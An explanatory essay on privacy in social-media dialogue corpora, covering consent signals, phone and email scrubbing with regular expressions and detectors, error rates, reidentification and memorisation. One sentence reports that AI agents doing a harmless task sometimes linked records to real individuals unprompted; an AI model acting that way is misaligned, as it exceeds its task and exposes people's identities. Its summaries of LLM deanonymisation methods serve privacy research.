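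Bluesky's User Intents proposal would let users publish account preferences on four kinds of reuse: generative AI, bulk datasets, public archiving and bridging to other networks. Users could allow or refuse each one, or state no preference. Fediverse Report explains that the preferences apply to the whole account and work like robots.txt: well-behaved collectors should follow them, but the law does not require it.

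When Jay Graber, then Bluesky's chief executive, discussed the plan in March 2025, some users took it as an invitation to AI companies. According to Slashdot, Graber replied that those companies were already scraping Bluesky, where everything is "public like a website is public". The technology writer Molly White called the plan a good proposal but saw a weakness in its reliance on scrapers to behave well, since some have already ignored robots.txt. White thought enforcement could be added later. A recorded refusal would at least prevent a collector from saying the user had never objected.

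In 2026 the developer ngerakines wrote that the categories were still too broad. Someone might let a chatbot look up a post to answer a question but refuse to have it used for training. bnewbold.net's *ATProto User Intents / AI-PREF Demo* is a working demonstration that also links to draft internet standards for AI preferences from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Those drafts raise the question of who gets to state a preference. Badii et al. (2025), in *AI Preferences Signaling*, asked the working group to consider how such signals affect people other than publishers.

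| Signal | Whose wish it states | Does it bind a collector? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | The site operator's | Not by itself | In use; EU regulators recommended in 2026 that developers heed it |
| Platform or server terms | The platform's or administrator's | Mainly those who accept them | In use, with different rules on each service |
| User Intents | Each user's | No | A proposal with a demonstration |
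| IETF AI preferences | Mainly the publisher's | No | Draft standards |

### Asking twelve people

Researchers can also ask for permission, as Bi and colleagues did with their 12 WeChat volunteers, who gave informed consent for academic research. The team, some of whom work at WeChat's AI centre, state that they took nothing from WeChat's internal systems. They removed personal identifiers and sensitive content, and anyone using the data must accept a licence that restricts it to research.

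The 270 conversations average 145 turns each. The researchers split the longest ones to get 580 samples, and ten trained annotators helped turn these into 1,250 test questions. MMChat has about 450 times as many dialogues, but they are so short that it has only about eight times as many turns. Roughly a hundred volunteers who each gave as much as these did could match that number of turns, but not MMChat's variety, because they would have far fewer people, jobs and meals to talk about than its many users. Most research groups could not collect the millions of conversations in MMChat's raw version by asking in this way.

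Consent also has a gap here, because every chat involves someone else and Bi and colleagues describe only the contributors' consent. If a contributor's friend did not also agree, the friend is in much the same position as someone who comments on another person's public photo, except that the friend was writing in private.

People who agree to share their posts may differ from those who refuse. *Donate or Create?* (2025) compared asking people for their real social-media posts with asking them to write new ones. Far more people declined when asked for real posts, and they commonly gave privacy as a reason. Participants asked for posts about a particular emotion were more likely to finish the study when that emotion was joy. Donated posts may therefore be more cheerful than posts on the platform as a whole.

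*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes that a "consent assembly" of users and non-users decide on everyone's behalf. The assembly would hear evidence, deliberate and then grant or refuse permission. This would give a say to people like Mei's father, who appear in other people's posts and have no setting of their own. In an illustrative scenario, the assembly refuses to let companies train on old images because the people who uploaded them could not have foreseen generative AI. A later assembly could decide differently about newer images.

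## Finding and removing phone numbers, emails and other identifiers in text

Few research groups ask people for permission to include their conversations in a corpus, so those people's privacy depends heavily on what the researchers remove before release. Scrubbing means automatically finding direct identifiers and deleting or masking them, or dropping the items that contain them. Zheng and colleagues dropped whole dialogues that might expose phone numbers or email addresses, but did not publish their rules or an error rate. Other researchers have described the main methods in detail and measured how often they fail.

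### Two text patterns

The simplest method is a regular expression, a short formula for the shape of a piece of text. In July 2026 the EDPB recommended regular expressions for filtering out personal data with a recognisable format, such as telephone and social security numbers. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) uses this one to find email addresses:

`[A-Za-z0-9._%+\-]+@[A-Za-z0-9.\-]+\.[A-Za-z]{2,5}`

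Square brackets list the characters that may fill one position, and a plus sign after them means "one or more". The pattern matches, in order:

1. one or more letters, digits or the marks `.` `_` `%` `+` `-`
2. an @ sign
3. one or more letters, digits, dots or hyphens
4. a dot and then two to five letters, such as ".com"

In "Write to mei.lin@example.com." the pattern stops matching at "com" because no letters follow the final full stop. It makes small errors, matching image file names such as logo@2x.png and dropping the last letter of addresses ending in ".museum".

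Phone numbers are harder because they have no @ sign. This pattern for US numbers is a simplified version of one from Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*:

`(?<!\d)\(?\d{3}\)?[-. ]?\d{3}[-. ]?\d{4}(?!\d)`

Here `\d` means any digit, a number in curly brackets gives the count, and a question mark after an item makes it optional. The pattern matches three digits, optionally in parentheses, then three more and then four, with at most one hyphen, dot or space between the groups. The pieces at the two ends prevent it from matching ten digits within a longer run of digits.

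A Weibo filter would need a different pattern, because mobile numbers in mainland China have eleven digits and begin with 1. Patterns often use `\b`, which stands for a word boundary, to mark the edges of a number, but this would miss a number typed straight after the Chinese word for "phone". Python treats Chinese characters as parts of words, so it finds no boundary between the word and the first digit.

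### Eight invented posts

The table shows what the two patterns do with some made-up posts. The numbers come from a range reserved for fiction.

| Post | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Ring me on 2025550143" | Hit | Ten digits in a row |
| "Ring me on 202 555 0143" | Hit | The pattern allows one space between groups |
| "2 0 2 5 5 5 0 1 4 3, no spam pls" | Miss | Spaces inside the groups |
| "two oh two, five five five, oh one four three" | Miss | No digits |
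| "Write to mei.lin@example.com" | Hit | Ordinary email address |
| "mei dot lin at example dot com" | Miss | No @ sign |
| "I'm soup_mei88 on WeChat" | Miss | A handle has no fixed shape |
| "Order 3125550188 still hasn't come" | False alarm | Ten digits in a row |

Recall is the share of real identifiers that a filter finds. Seven of these posts contain a contact detail and the patterns find three, so recall is 43%. Precision is the share of a filter's flags that are correct. Three of the four flags here are correct, so precision is 75%. These posts are deliberately difficult examples, and most people probably type their phone numbers in the ordinary way.

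Extra checks can remove some false alarms. Payment card numbers have a check digit that a program can verify, but phone numbers don't, so Subramani and colleagues rely on other clues. They reject invalid area codes, placeholders such as 1234567890, and the first ten digits of pi. They also reject a number if one of 22 words or symbols, including "tracking", "ticket" and "isbn", appears in the 20 characters before it. The order number in the table would still be mistaken for a phone number, because 312 is Chicago's area code and "order" isn't on the list.

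These checks can also make the filter miss real phone numbers. In "Got a ticket! Text 202 555 0143", the word "ticket" would make it ignore a genuine number. The pattern that Subramani and colleagues published also requires a space or line break before the number, so it would miss a comment that consists only of a number. This may seldom matter on a web page, but people write such comments when a friend asks for their number.

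### The same rates in a million dialogues

Suppose a corpus has one million dialogues, of which 0.5% contain a phone number. A filter has 95% recall and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean dialogues. These figures are invented for illustration.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a phone number | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Contains none | 995 | 994,005 | 995,000 |

Precision is about 83%, since 4,750 of the 5,745 flagged dialogues contain phone numbers. If the researchers drop every flagged dialogue, they lose 995 without phone numbers and still publish 250 with phone numbers in them.

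Precision also depends on how common phone numbers are. If only 0.05% of dialogues contained one, the same filter would find 475 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so its precision would fall to 32%. This is one reason for the poor results on web text. Subramani and colleagues ran their detectors over the Pile, a large training corpus from 2020, and checked samples of the matches by hand. They estimated that 77% of the 16.4 million email matches were real, but only 22% of the 1.28 million matches for US phone numbers without a country code.

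They measured only precision. To measure recall, researchers have to search the items that the filter did not flag, where identifiers are rare. In the invented corpus, about one unflagged dialogue in 4,000 contains a phone number, so someone would have to read 100,000 unflagged dialogues to find about 25 with a phone number.

MMChat's annotators reviewed about that many dialogues. Zheng and colleagues could have asked them to mark contact details as well, and then estimated how many had got past the filter.

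A model trained on the corpus can also reproduce identifiers that were missed. Subramani and colleagues took 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses they had confirmed in the Pile, and prompted language models trained on it with the text that preceded each one. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the identifiers exactly, including about 20% of the email addresses but only 3% to 5% of the phone numbers.

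### Models that use the surrounding words

A trained labelling model can use the words around a number as well as its format. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes one small enough to run on a laptop. The model splits a text into tokens and scores each token against 33 labels. One label means "nothing private". The other 32 mark the beginning, inside, end or whole of an item in one of eight categories, including people's names, addresses, phone numbers and passwords. A second step picks the best consistent sequence of labels, so the "end" of a phone number can't appear without a beginning. Users can adjust this step to catch more identifiers, but doing so also produces more false alarms.

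The model relies heavily on nearby wording to identify phone numbers. On machine-written English test sentences, it found 92% of phone numbers that followed a phrase such as "this is my home landline number", 57% when the phrase came after the number, and 32% when the number stood alone. It found at least 96% of email addresses in all three cases. In a conversation, the phrase and the number are often in different people's messages, so a researcher should give the model the whole dialogue rather than one comment at a time.

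The filter detects disguised identifiers better than text patterns do. De Bourcy and colleagues report 67% recall when digits are spelled out as words and 63% with unusual spacing. When people write "at" and "dot" for the symbols in email and web addresses, recall is 98%, but 44% of the flags in that test were wrong. They warn that the filter does not guarantee anonymity and recommend using it as one layer among several.

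Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, compared their own smaller detector with Privacy Filter and two others. They set each detector's threshold so that, for each type of identifier, it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real conversations between people and a chatbot. They then measured recall on two public test sets of machine-written text, AI4Privacy and Nemotron.

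| Identifier | Hsu and Berlin's detector, AI4Privacy | Same detector, Nemotron | Privacy Filter, AI4Privacy | Privacy Filter, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| Phone number | 90.4% | 99.5% | 94.8% | 86.6% |
| Credit card number | 97.6% | 99.7% | Not compared | Not compared |
| US social security number | 92.3% | 99.1% | Not compared | Not compared |
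| Tax number | 85.4% | 96.9% | Not compared | Not compared |

For phone numbers, each detector beats the other on one of the test sets, so a single published recall figure is a poor guide to performance on a new corpus. Recall also depends on how identifiers are labelled. The figures above use labels that Hsu and Berlin had a language model assign according to their own written rules. Under AI4Privacy's original labels, the recall of Hsu and Berlin's detector for social security numbers falls from 92% to 24%, although its output is the same. The original labels often count a string as an identifier when nothing in the sentence indicates what it is. For example, they mark a passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!"

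Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle for a corpus of MMChat's size. Hsu and Berlin's detector handled about 60 chats per second on one graphics processor. At that rate, it would process MMChat's 120,840 dialogues in 34 minutes and the original 32.4 million in just over six days. Zheng and colleagues didn't have these models in 2021, but anyone could now run one on the text they released.

### Names, addresses and Chinese text

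Names and addresses are harder to find than phone numbers because they vary so much between cultures. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the model of that name on 32 public test sets. Its average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was 0.78 for email addresses, 0.76 for phone numbers, 0.49 for addresses and 0.40 for names. On the test sets for personal data, the model usually found 70% to 85% of the identifiers, but often half or more of its flags were wrong.

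The results for Chinese differ widely:

- De Bourcy and colleagues measured 92% recall and 91% precision on machine-written Mandarin text. In a separate test with short sentences that named the type of identifier first, recall was 79% for Mandarin and 96% for English.
- Uppala found an F1 of only 0.14 for people's names in Chinese, against 0.40 in English. This test probably makes the model look worse than it is, because it counts every person's name, while the developers trained Privacy Filter to label the names of private individuals.
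- *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025) reports 71% recall and 65% precision for mainland Chinese text in the last of three phases. It missed 331 of 1,139 identifiers.

None of these figures comes from Weibo comments, which are short and informal. A current model would probably find most ordinary phone numbers and email addresses in MMChat but miss many more of the names.

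Large language models can also detect identifiers. *RAT-Bench* (2026) reprints a prompt from Anthropic that instructs a model to replace names, phone numbers and addresses with XXX, including any that people may have disguised with spaces or line breaks. If the text contains no such details, the model is to copy it word for word.

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on 1,000 machine-written records in 25 languages, including Chinese. Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool that combines text patterns with a name recogniser, found 23% of complete mentions and 2% of partial ones, such as the last four digits of a number. GPT-4.1 found 78% of the partial mentions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 84%. The test covers 51 types of information, including religion and job titles, so Presidio's 23% doesn't measure how well it finds phone numbers in particular.

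A language model that rewrites a text to remove identifiers may also change other words. To avoid this, Vats and colleagues asked the model only to list the identifiers, then used a program to find them in the original. Researchers who use a commercial model must also send it the unscrubbed conversations, so another company receives the details they are trying to remove.

### Drop, tag or substitute

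When a filter finds an identifier in a post such as "Ring Mei on 202 555 0143", the researchers have to decide what to do with it.

| Choice | What remains | After a false alarm | If the filter missed another detail in the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the dialogue | Nothing | The corpus loses a harmless dialogue | That detail goes too |
| Replace with a tag | "Ring [NAME] on [PHONE]" | An order number becomes "[PHONE]" | It stays, and stands out |
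| Substitute an invented value | "Ring Ana on 303 555 0126" | An order number changes without notice | It stays, but looks like the invented ones |

Dropping the whole conversation gives the most privacy for each correct match, because it also removes whatever else people said about themselves. This suited MMChat, where other rules had already discarded more than 99% of the dialogues and losing a few more in every thousand would hardly matter. It would have suited Bi and colleagues' small set of long WeChat conversations much less, because many of them probably mention a name or number somewhere. Dropping can also skew a corpus, since conversations where people arrange to meet or sell things are especially likely to contain contact details.

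Replacing identifiers with tags preserves the rest of the conversation and shows readers where the researchers removed something. But a model trained on the result may learn to write "[PHONE]" in its replies. Tags also make the filter's mistakes easier to exploit, because once the numbers it caught are replaced, a stranger who searches for ten-digit strings will find mostly the ones it missed.

*CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, replaces identifiers with invented values because tags such as "[PERSON]" disrupt a document's structure and lower the quality of questions and answers generated from it. It replaces a name with the same invented name throughout one sample so that readers can follow who is who, and picks new names for the next sample so that nobody can use them to connect one person's texts. The toolkit finds identifiers with Presidio, so anything Presidio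 misses remains in the text. An invented phone number may also belong to a real person. Researchers can avoid this by using numbers reserved for fiction, but anyone can tell that those are invented.

### What large text corpora do now

Corpora for training general language models can contain trillions of tokens. Subramani and colleagues consider model-based detectors far too slow at that scale, and note that developers who filter at all tend to use text patterns. Dolma, a three-trillion-token corpus from 2024, used an older set of patterns called WIMBD. When Subramani and colleagues tested those patterns on the Pile, almost none of the sampled strings flagged as phone numbers were real phone numbers, and the patterns missed numbers with the US country code. If Dolma's text is similar, its developers probably masked many strings that were not phone numbers.

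More recent releases take different approaches:

- *The German Commons* (2025), a corpus of 154 billion tokens, combines text patterns with Presidio. Its makers replace email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses, card and bank account numbers and web addresses with generic stand-ins. They publish the list of stand-ins, so users can find the replacements and change them. People's names are not among the types they remove.
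- *PhreshPhish* (2025), a collection of genuine and fraudulent web pages, drops a genuine page if its address contains the name of someone who is not a public figure. Its makers left email addresses and phone numbers in the pages, because they would have had to tell private ones from customer-support lines.
- *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss family of open language models. Its developers removed personally identifiable information from the training text and also tried to limit memorisation. During training, they leave out about 2% of tokens when they score the model's predictions, which makes it harder for the model to learn a long passage exactly.

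The last method probably protects short identifiers less. If a phone number takes up ten tokens and training skips 2% of tokens at random, there is about an 82% chance that it skips none of the ten.

In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) kept both measures when they extended the models to images and sound in October 2026. Their text pipeline still removes personal information, but for images and audio they mostly rely on the original publishers' filtering. If those publishers describe their filters as briefly as Zheng and colleagues did, the developers can't know how many identifiers remain in the data.

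Makers of social-media dialogue corpora still often give little detail about how they remove private information. For *PanoSent*, Luo, Fei and colleagues (2024) collected conversations from Weibo, Reddit and other platforms, and screened out private content by hand and with automated filters such as keyword lists. They don't give their rules for private content or say how much of it they found. Human reviewers can catch a spelled-out phone number or a WeChat handle that pattern matching would miss, but without a count, readers can't tell how often they did.

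## What still identifies people after scrubbing

Even a filter that never made mistakes would remove nothing from Mei's conversation about the soup, because neither woman typed a phone number, an email address or an account name. The corpus would still contain the news about Mei's father and his heart pills, and Mei's cousins would recognize him.

Removing direct identifiers from a text doesn't make it anonymous. Data are anonymous only if nobody can link them to a person by any means they are reasonably likely to use. If someone with further information could still make the connection, the data are pseudonymised, however thoroughly the researchers replaced the names. EU law has its own test for this distinction, but in practice it depends on what further information exists and how much work it takes to use it.

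### Searching for the exact words

The original post is often the easiest way to identify someone after scrubbing, because a search engine can find it from its wording. *Don't quote me* (Ayers, Caputi and colleagues, 2018) examined 112 health articles that used Twitter data, 81 of which quoted at least one tweet. In 68 of those 81 articles (84%), the researchers traced at least one quoted tweet to the account that posted it. The rate for individual tweets may be lower. Only one of the 112 articles reported having consent to disclose identifying information.

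Some researchers reword quotations so that they are harder to trace to the original post. In *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, Reagle (2022) tested 22 reports by searching for their quotations on Reddit, on Google and in Pushshift, a third-party copy of Reddit. The searches found sources for all three reports that quoted word for word, and for 11 of the 19 whose researchers said they had reworded quotations. They found the sources of 38 of 41 verbatim quotations and at least 53 of about 135 reworded ones.

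Many of the failed rewordings had barely changed the text. One research team had added a single adjective to a twenty-word phrase, and several had left original quotations in by mistake, in at least one case while revising a paper for a journal. Rewording worked better when researchers searched for their own altered phrases and kept changing them until the search no longer found the original post. One researcher who did this had eight phrases in the sample, and Reagle did not find the source of any of them.

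Deleting a post did not always prevent it from being found, because Pushshift often kept a copy. Reagle found phrases from deleted posts in four of the reports. Finding a post reveals an account, though not necessarily a legal name, and Reagle did not try to identify anyone. But a reader who finds the account can usually read the person's other posts.

Researchers often quote social-media posts with little disguise. *Reporting of Ethical Considerations in Qualitative Research Utilizing Social Media Data* covers 108 health studies, of which 76 quoted posts in their original language. In 52 of those 76, every quotation was verbatim. The researchers described steps to de-identify users in only 17 of those 52.

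An article that quotes a few posts can reword them so that they are harder to find by searching. A dialogue corpus consists entirely of posts, and rewording them all would spoil it as a record of how people talk. Even if a tag replaces a phone number, someone can still find the original post by searching for the words around it.

MMChat's messages are short, which probably gives some protection, since Reagle left out phrases of ten words or fewer as too short to search for usefully. Longer comments lack this protection if a search engine has indexed them. Neither Reagle nor Ayers and colleagues tested Weibo, so their rates can't be applied directly to MMChat.

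### Many posts under one number

A corpus can also reveal people by showing which posts belong together. Qian, Li and colleagues (2021) collected a year of public Weibo posts and replies for *Pchatbot*, along with questions and answers from five Chinese legal-advice sites. They used text patterns and name-recognition models to replace phone numbers, email addresses, names and street addresses with placeholders. As described, this filter is more thorough than MMChat's.

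Every message in Pchatbot has a user number and the time of posting. The numbers replace account names, and Qian and colleagues call them anonymised, but anyone with the files can still gather all the messages under one number and put them in order. The researchers intended this because they wanted chatbots to learn a person's interests, vocabulary and way of speaking from that person's past messages.

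The Weibo part of Pchatbot holds 139 million pairs of posts and replies, with about six replies from each of 23.4 million people. One subset prepared for training has 420,000 users with an average history of 32 messages. On the legal sites, 5.2 million people posted 20.1 million times, almost four posts each. A question about divorce and a later one about an unpaid loan may each be harmless alone, but if the same person posted both, they would carry the same user number in Pchatbot.

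A small calculation with invented figures shows why joining posts matters. Take a city of five million adults, and one user who mentions three things in three different posts:

| Detail in the post | Share of adults it fits | People left if the posts are separate | People left if the posts are joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works as a nurse | 1 in 200 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Grew up in a certain distant province | 1 in 50 | 100,000 | 500 |
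| Has twins | 1 in 100 | 50,000 | 5 |

The last column assumes that the three traits are unrelated, which is only roughly true of real people. Even so, each post alone leaves at least 25,000 candidates, while the three together leave about five, from whom a colleague could probably pick out the right person.

Joining a person's posts also makes the filter's mistakes more harmful. If one message in a thousand still contains its author's name, a person with 32 messages has about a 3% chance of being named in at least one. That message then identifies the author of the other 31.

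Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how much a longer posting history helps to reidentify someone. They took 9,781 Reddit users who had written both in the main film community and in smaller ones, and treated each user's posts in the two places as if they came from different people. They reduced each set of posts to a list of films with estimated ratings, which are not usually thought of as identifiers, and had language models try to pair the lists. When they set the system so that 90% of its answers were correct, it paired 3.1% of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

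MMChat has no user IDs, so two conversations by the same person normally cannot be linked unless the image addresses connect them. In this respect MMChat reveals less than Pchatbot, although Qian and colleagues describe more careful scrubbing for Pchatbot and ask researchers to apply for the files. Without user IDs, researchers also cannot use MMChat to study how one person talks over time.

### Inferring traits and matching accounts

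People reveal a lot about themselves without stating it. *Protecting Vulnerable Voices* (Jangra, De and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who mentions uterine cancer, which indirectly reveals their sex at birth. The study examined 3,264 first-person posts and comments by active members of a Reddit community for LGBT people and found personal disclosures in 1,183. Of the nearly 3,000 passages marked as disclosures, only 118 gave a name. Most of the rest concerned topics such as gender, sexuality, work, family and mental health, which a filter for contact details would not remove.

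Language models can make such inferences in bulk. In 2023 Staab and colleagues showed that models could infer traits such as location, occupation and income from Reddit posts. Lermen and colleagues describe those models as accurate but reliant on clues that a skilled investigator would also notice. The models need less time than an investigator, who would spend hours on each person.

Lermen and colleagues tested whether posts on Reddit and Hacker News, a discussion site for technology workers, could reveal who someone is, beyond details such as their city and job. They needed cases where they knew the right answer. For Hacker News, they chose people who had linked to their own LinkedIn page, and removed names, account names and links before the test. For Reddit, they split each person's comments into two periods at least a year apart. They also tested a set of partly redacted interviews with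 scientists, published by the AI company Anthropic.

| Test | People to identify | Correctly identified | Share of answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users, by an AI agent searching the web | 338 | 67% | 90% |
| LinkedIn profiles, matched against 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 987 | 45% | 99% |
| Reddit histories, matched across the gap | 5,000 | About a third | 99% |
| Redacted interviews with scientists, by an AI agent searching the web | 33 | 9 people (27%) | 82% |

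An older method, adapted from an attack on film ratings that Netflix had released, identified 0.1% of the LinkedIn users at the same 99% standard. The agent that searched the web cost $1 to $4 per person.

Lermen and colleagues warn that the success rates may overstate how often ordinary users would be identified. Someone who links a Hacker News account to LinkedIn is not trying to hide, and probably gives away more in other comments. Two halves of one Reddit account resemble each other more than a person's main account resembles a secret one. For the interviews, the researchers had no confirmed identities to check against, so they judged the matches themselves. They think the rate of wrong answers is a better guide to real use, because a cautious system should decline to answer when the evidence is weak.

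Lermen and colleagues also can't rule out that the models had memorised some of the Reddit and Hacker News text in training. Longer reasoning improved the results substantially, which suggests that memory alone doesn't explain them. Identifying people is also harder with some kinds of text. They cite an earlier study in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

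Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found the same general pattern when they gave AI agents very little information about each person in the Netflix data. The agents recovered 79.2% of identities, against 56.0% for a classical matching method. In a separate test, agents doing a harmless task sometimes linked records to individuals without being asked.

*AgentDoxx* (2026) restates an argument from 2009 that data may look safe when published but become identifiable later, as other information accumulates. The tools for reading a corpus also change after its release. MMChat, for example, dates from 2021 and could not have been tested against the models of 2026.

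### Content that no list of identifiers covers

Some text can hurt people even if a stranger never learns their name. A post about an affair can do harm if just one reader recognises the couple. Reagle points out that people can also feel exposed, or have to abandon a pseudonym they have used for years, without anyone discovering their legal identity.

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined what remained in WildChat after its makers had removed identifiers with Microsoft's Presidio tool. WildChat is a public corpus of one million conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbot models, not social-media posts. The users had agreed to share their conversations in return for free access.

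Mireshghallah and colleagues ran a commercial Microsoft detector on a sample of 5,000 English conversations, with at most one from each internet address. After the first filter, more than 70% still contained something the detector counted as personally identifiable. This count is broad. Names of people and organisations made up most of it, and some of the people were fictional because many users were asking for stories. Email and street addresses were among the rarest finds, but when the researchers checked those by hand, almost all were correctly labelled and many belonged to real people. One string marked as a passport number was also correctly labelled.

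Almost 15% of the conversations touched on a sensitive subject that identifier detectors don't look for, such as sexual preferences or drug use. In the researchers' more detailed count, 6.3% contained sexual or erotic material, 4.1% concerned health, 3.3% personal relationships and 2.0% emotions or mental health. They used GPT-4 to assign these labels and, checking samples by hand, found them correct 87% of the time on average.

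The percentages don't apply to Weibo or Reddit. Someone may ask a chatbot about steroids and never mention them to friends, and Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that some people used WildChat to hide what they were doing. Social posts, by contrast, are full of other people's news. Detectors miss the same kind of disclosure in both, because they look for strings such as names and numbers, and "my parents are getting divorced" contains none.

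Filtering out sensitive subjects by keyword would miss Mei's remark about her father's pills. Qian and colleagues did something similar for Pchatbot, dropping every exchange that contained a word from a list of pornographic, abusive and political terms, but no word in Mei's remark would belong on such a list. A filter broad enough to catch it would remove much of the ordinary conversation for which researchers collect these corpora.

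### What a trained model retains

Personal details can also survive in a model trained on the corpus through memorisation, in which the model retains training passages or images closely enough to reproduce them. For example, training can make a particular phone number the most likely continuation of a particular sentence.

In Subramani and colleagues' test on the Pile, a model reproduced about one in seven identifiers when prompted with the text that came before each one. Someone who already has that text often has the identifier too, so the figure is a better measure of what the model retained than of the danger to any one person. The model was also far smaller than today's leading ones, and the developers of those models usually don't publish the training data that outsiders would need to repeat the test on them.

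Researchers have three main ways to reduce the problem, and each works at a different point:

| Measure | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Scrubbing | The model never sees the identifiers that the filter caught | Identifiers the filter missed, and everything else people said |
| Deduplication | The model sees repeated passages fewer times | Details that appear only once |
| Differential privacy | Each record has a limited effect on the finished model | The corpus itself, which stays as readable as before |

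Deduplication, the removal of repeated copies of a text, helps because models memorise a passage more readily the more often it appears in their training data. Dialogue researchers usually do it to stop chatbots from giving the same dull answers. Qian and colleagues, for instance, kept up to 10,000 copies of an identical message in Pchatbot's Weibo part. That limit may improve a chatbot's conversation, but it would do little to prevent memorisation.

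Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect a result. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two corpora D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible finished models:

`P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) in S] + δ`

P stands for probability, ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where it fails. Developers usually provide this guarantee by capping the influence of each training example and adding random noise, which tends to make the model somewhat worse.

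Suppose a model trained without Mei's phone number would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing it. Ignoring δ, if ε is 1, adding a post that contains the number can raise that chance to at most about 2.7 in a million. If ε is 8, the limit is about 3,000 in a million. Two developers can therefore both truthfully say they used differential privacy while offering very different protection.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If each post is a record, ε = 1 per post becomes ε = 32 for a person with 32 posts, which is practically no guarantee. Developers can treat everything a person wrote as one record, but then they need to know which posts belong together, at least during training. Even then, the guarantee wouldn't cover Mei's number if a friend repeated it in their own post.

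A model may also identify someone without reproducing any training text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Iyyer (2026) asked current models who wrote a single piece of writing, without giving them web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the correct account for 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. It also named the correct reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous machine-learning conference reviews that the organisers had never made public.

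After scrubbing, a model may still recognize people who have written a great deal online by their writing. Iyyer found that a model's accuracy in naming an author depends on how much of that author's writing it saw in training, so someone with six comments on Weibo is probably in little danger. A model can only name an account that it has seen alongside that person's writing, so removing account names would work if everyone did it. But scrubbing one corpus doesn't help prolific writers much, because the same posts usually remain on the open web with the names attached.

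### What scrubbing still prevents

Scrubbing is still useful. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have broken many anonymisation techniques, but argue that such techniques can still offer some protection. Scrubbing prevents the harms that are easiest to cause. If a corpus contains phone numbers, anyone can extract them in seconds with a text pattern and send spam, without knowing who the people are or reading what they wrote.

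Identifying people from the remaining text takes more effort. At Lermen and colleagues' price of $1 to $4 per person, trying everyone who replied in the Weibo part of Pchatbot would cost at least $23 million, and most of those people's histories are probably too short for the method to work. This would hinder a spammer, but not a former partner, employer or anyone else interested in one particular person. The price will probably fall.

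Scrubbing also protects people from accidental exposure. A model can't memorise a phone number from a corpus that doesn't contain it, and a student browsing the files won't come across a stranger's home address if it has been removed. Even an imperfect filter gives this protection for the details it removes.

Because some risk remains, Jones and colleagues recommend that researchers vet the people who receive a dataset instead of releasing it to everyone. Qian and colleagues' application form for Pchatbot is a step in that direction, but MMChat's download links are open to anyone.

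### Replacing real posts with synthetic ones

Researchers can also publish invented posts modelled on real ones. Jangra and colleagues tried this with Reddit posts in which they had marked personal disclosures. They used three small language models, run on private machines, to rewrite each post as a different story with similar kinds of personal information. The rewrites were meant to change the person's age, job or home town but keep the tone, slang and spelling mistakes.

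The synthetic posts had to be useful, look real and not lead back to the original author. They did well on the first two requirements. A classifier trained to recognise personal disclosures scored about as well on the synthetic posts as on the real ones. When 100 people tried to pick the human-written post out of a pair, 54% succeeded, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

To check whether the synthetic posts led back to real users, the researchers searched Google for the text of each one and compared it with any Reddit posts and comments in the first ten results. They used several measures of similarity, including METEOR, which scores the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1. They discarded the 50 synthetic posts, out of 2,938, that scored above 0.5 on METEOR.

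This test addresses the risk that Ayers and colleagues measured, but it isn't very strict. Google is unreliable for finding Reddit posts. In Reagle's study, it returned none of the 18 verbatim quotations from one report, though Reagle found 17 of them by other means. Jangra and colleagues don't report searching for the original posts in the same way, so it isn't clear how often their test would have found a post copied word for word.

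The test also doesn't address the newer methods. One of the three models, Llama 2, stayed much closer to the originals than the others. All three kept the style of the originals almost intact, with similarity scores of 0.96 to 0.98. Jangra and colleagues count this as a success because it makes the posts realistic, but a recognisable style may also help a model name an author from a single comment. Nobody appears to have tested whether a model could do this with these posts, though changing the facts of the story should make it harder.

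Synthetic posts are almost certainly safer to publish than the real ones, especially for people who could face harassment if identified. They suit a narrow purpose, here training software to spot disclosures, and as single posts they don't replace conversations like those in MMChat. On the download page for *Protecting Vulnerable Voices*, the researchers still ask people to fill in a form, use the data only for non-profit research or teaching, keep it within their own research group and not try to de-anonymise it.

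## Releasing image addresses instead of images

Zheng and colleagues chose an address-only release for MMChat's pictures. A release of this kind contains the web addresses of images, usually with a download script, and not the images themselves. It works as follows:

1. Researchers publish a file in which each row holds some text and the address of an image.
2. A user runs the script, which sends a request to each address.
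3. The host, meaning whoever runs the server where the image is stored, sends back either the image or an error.
4. The script saves the images it receives on the user's own computer.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) is a study of CommonPool, a dataset published in April 2023 that lists the addresses and captions of 12.8 billion images from across the web. Hong, Hutson and colleagues point out that anyone who wants the images has to scrape the web for them again.

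The main privacy argument for releasing addresses is that people can change their minds. If someone deletes a photo, the host should stop serving it, and people who run the download script later won't get it. The platform also keeps some control, because it can block the script or require a login.

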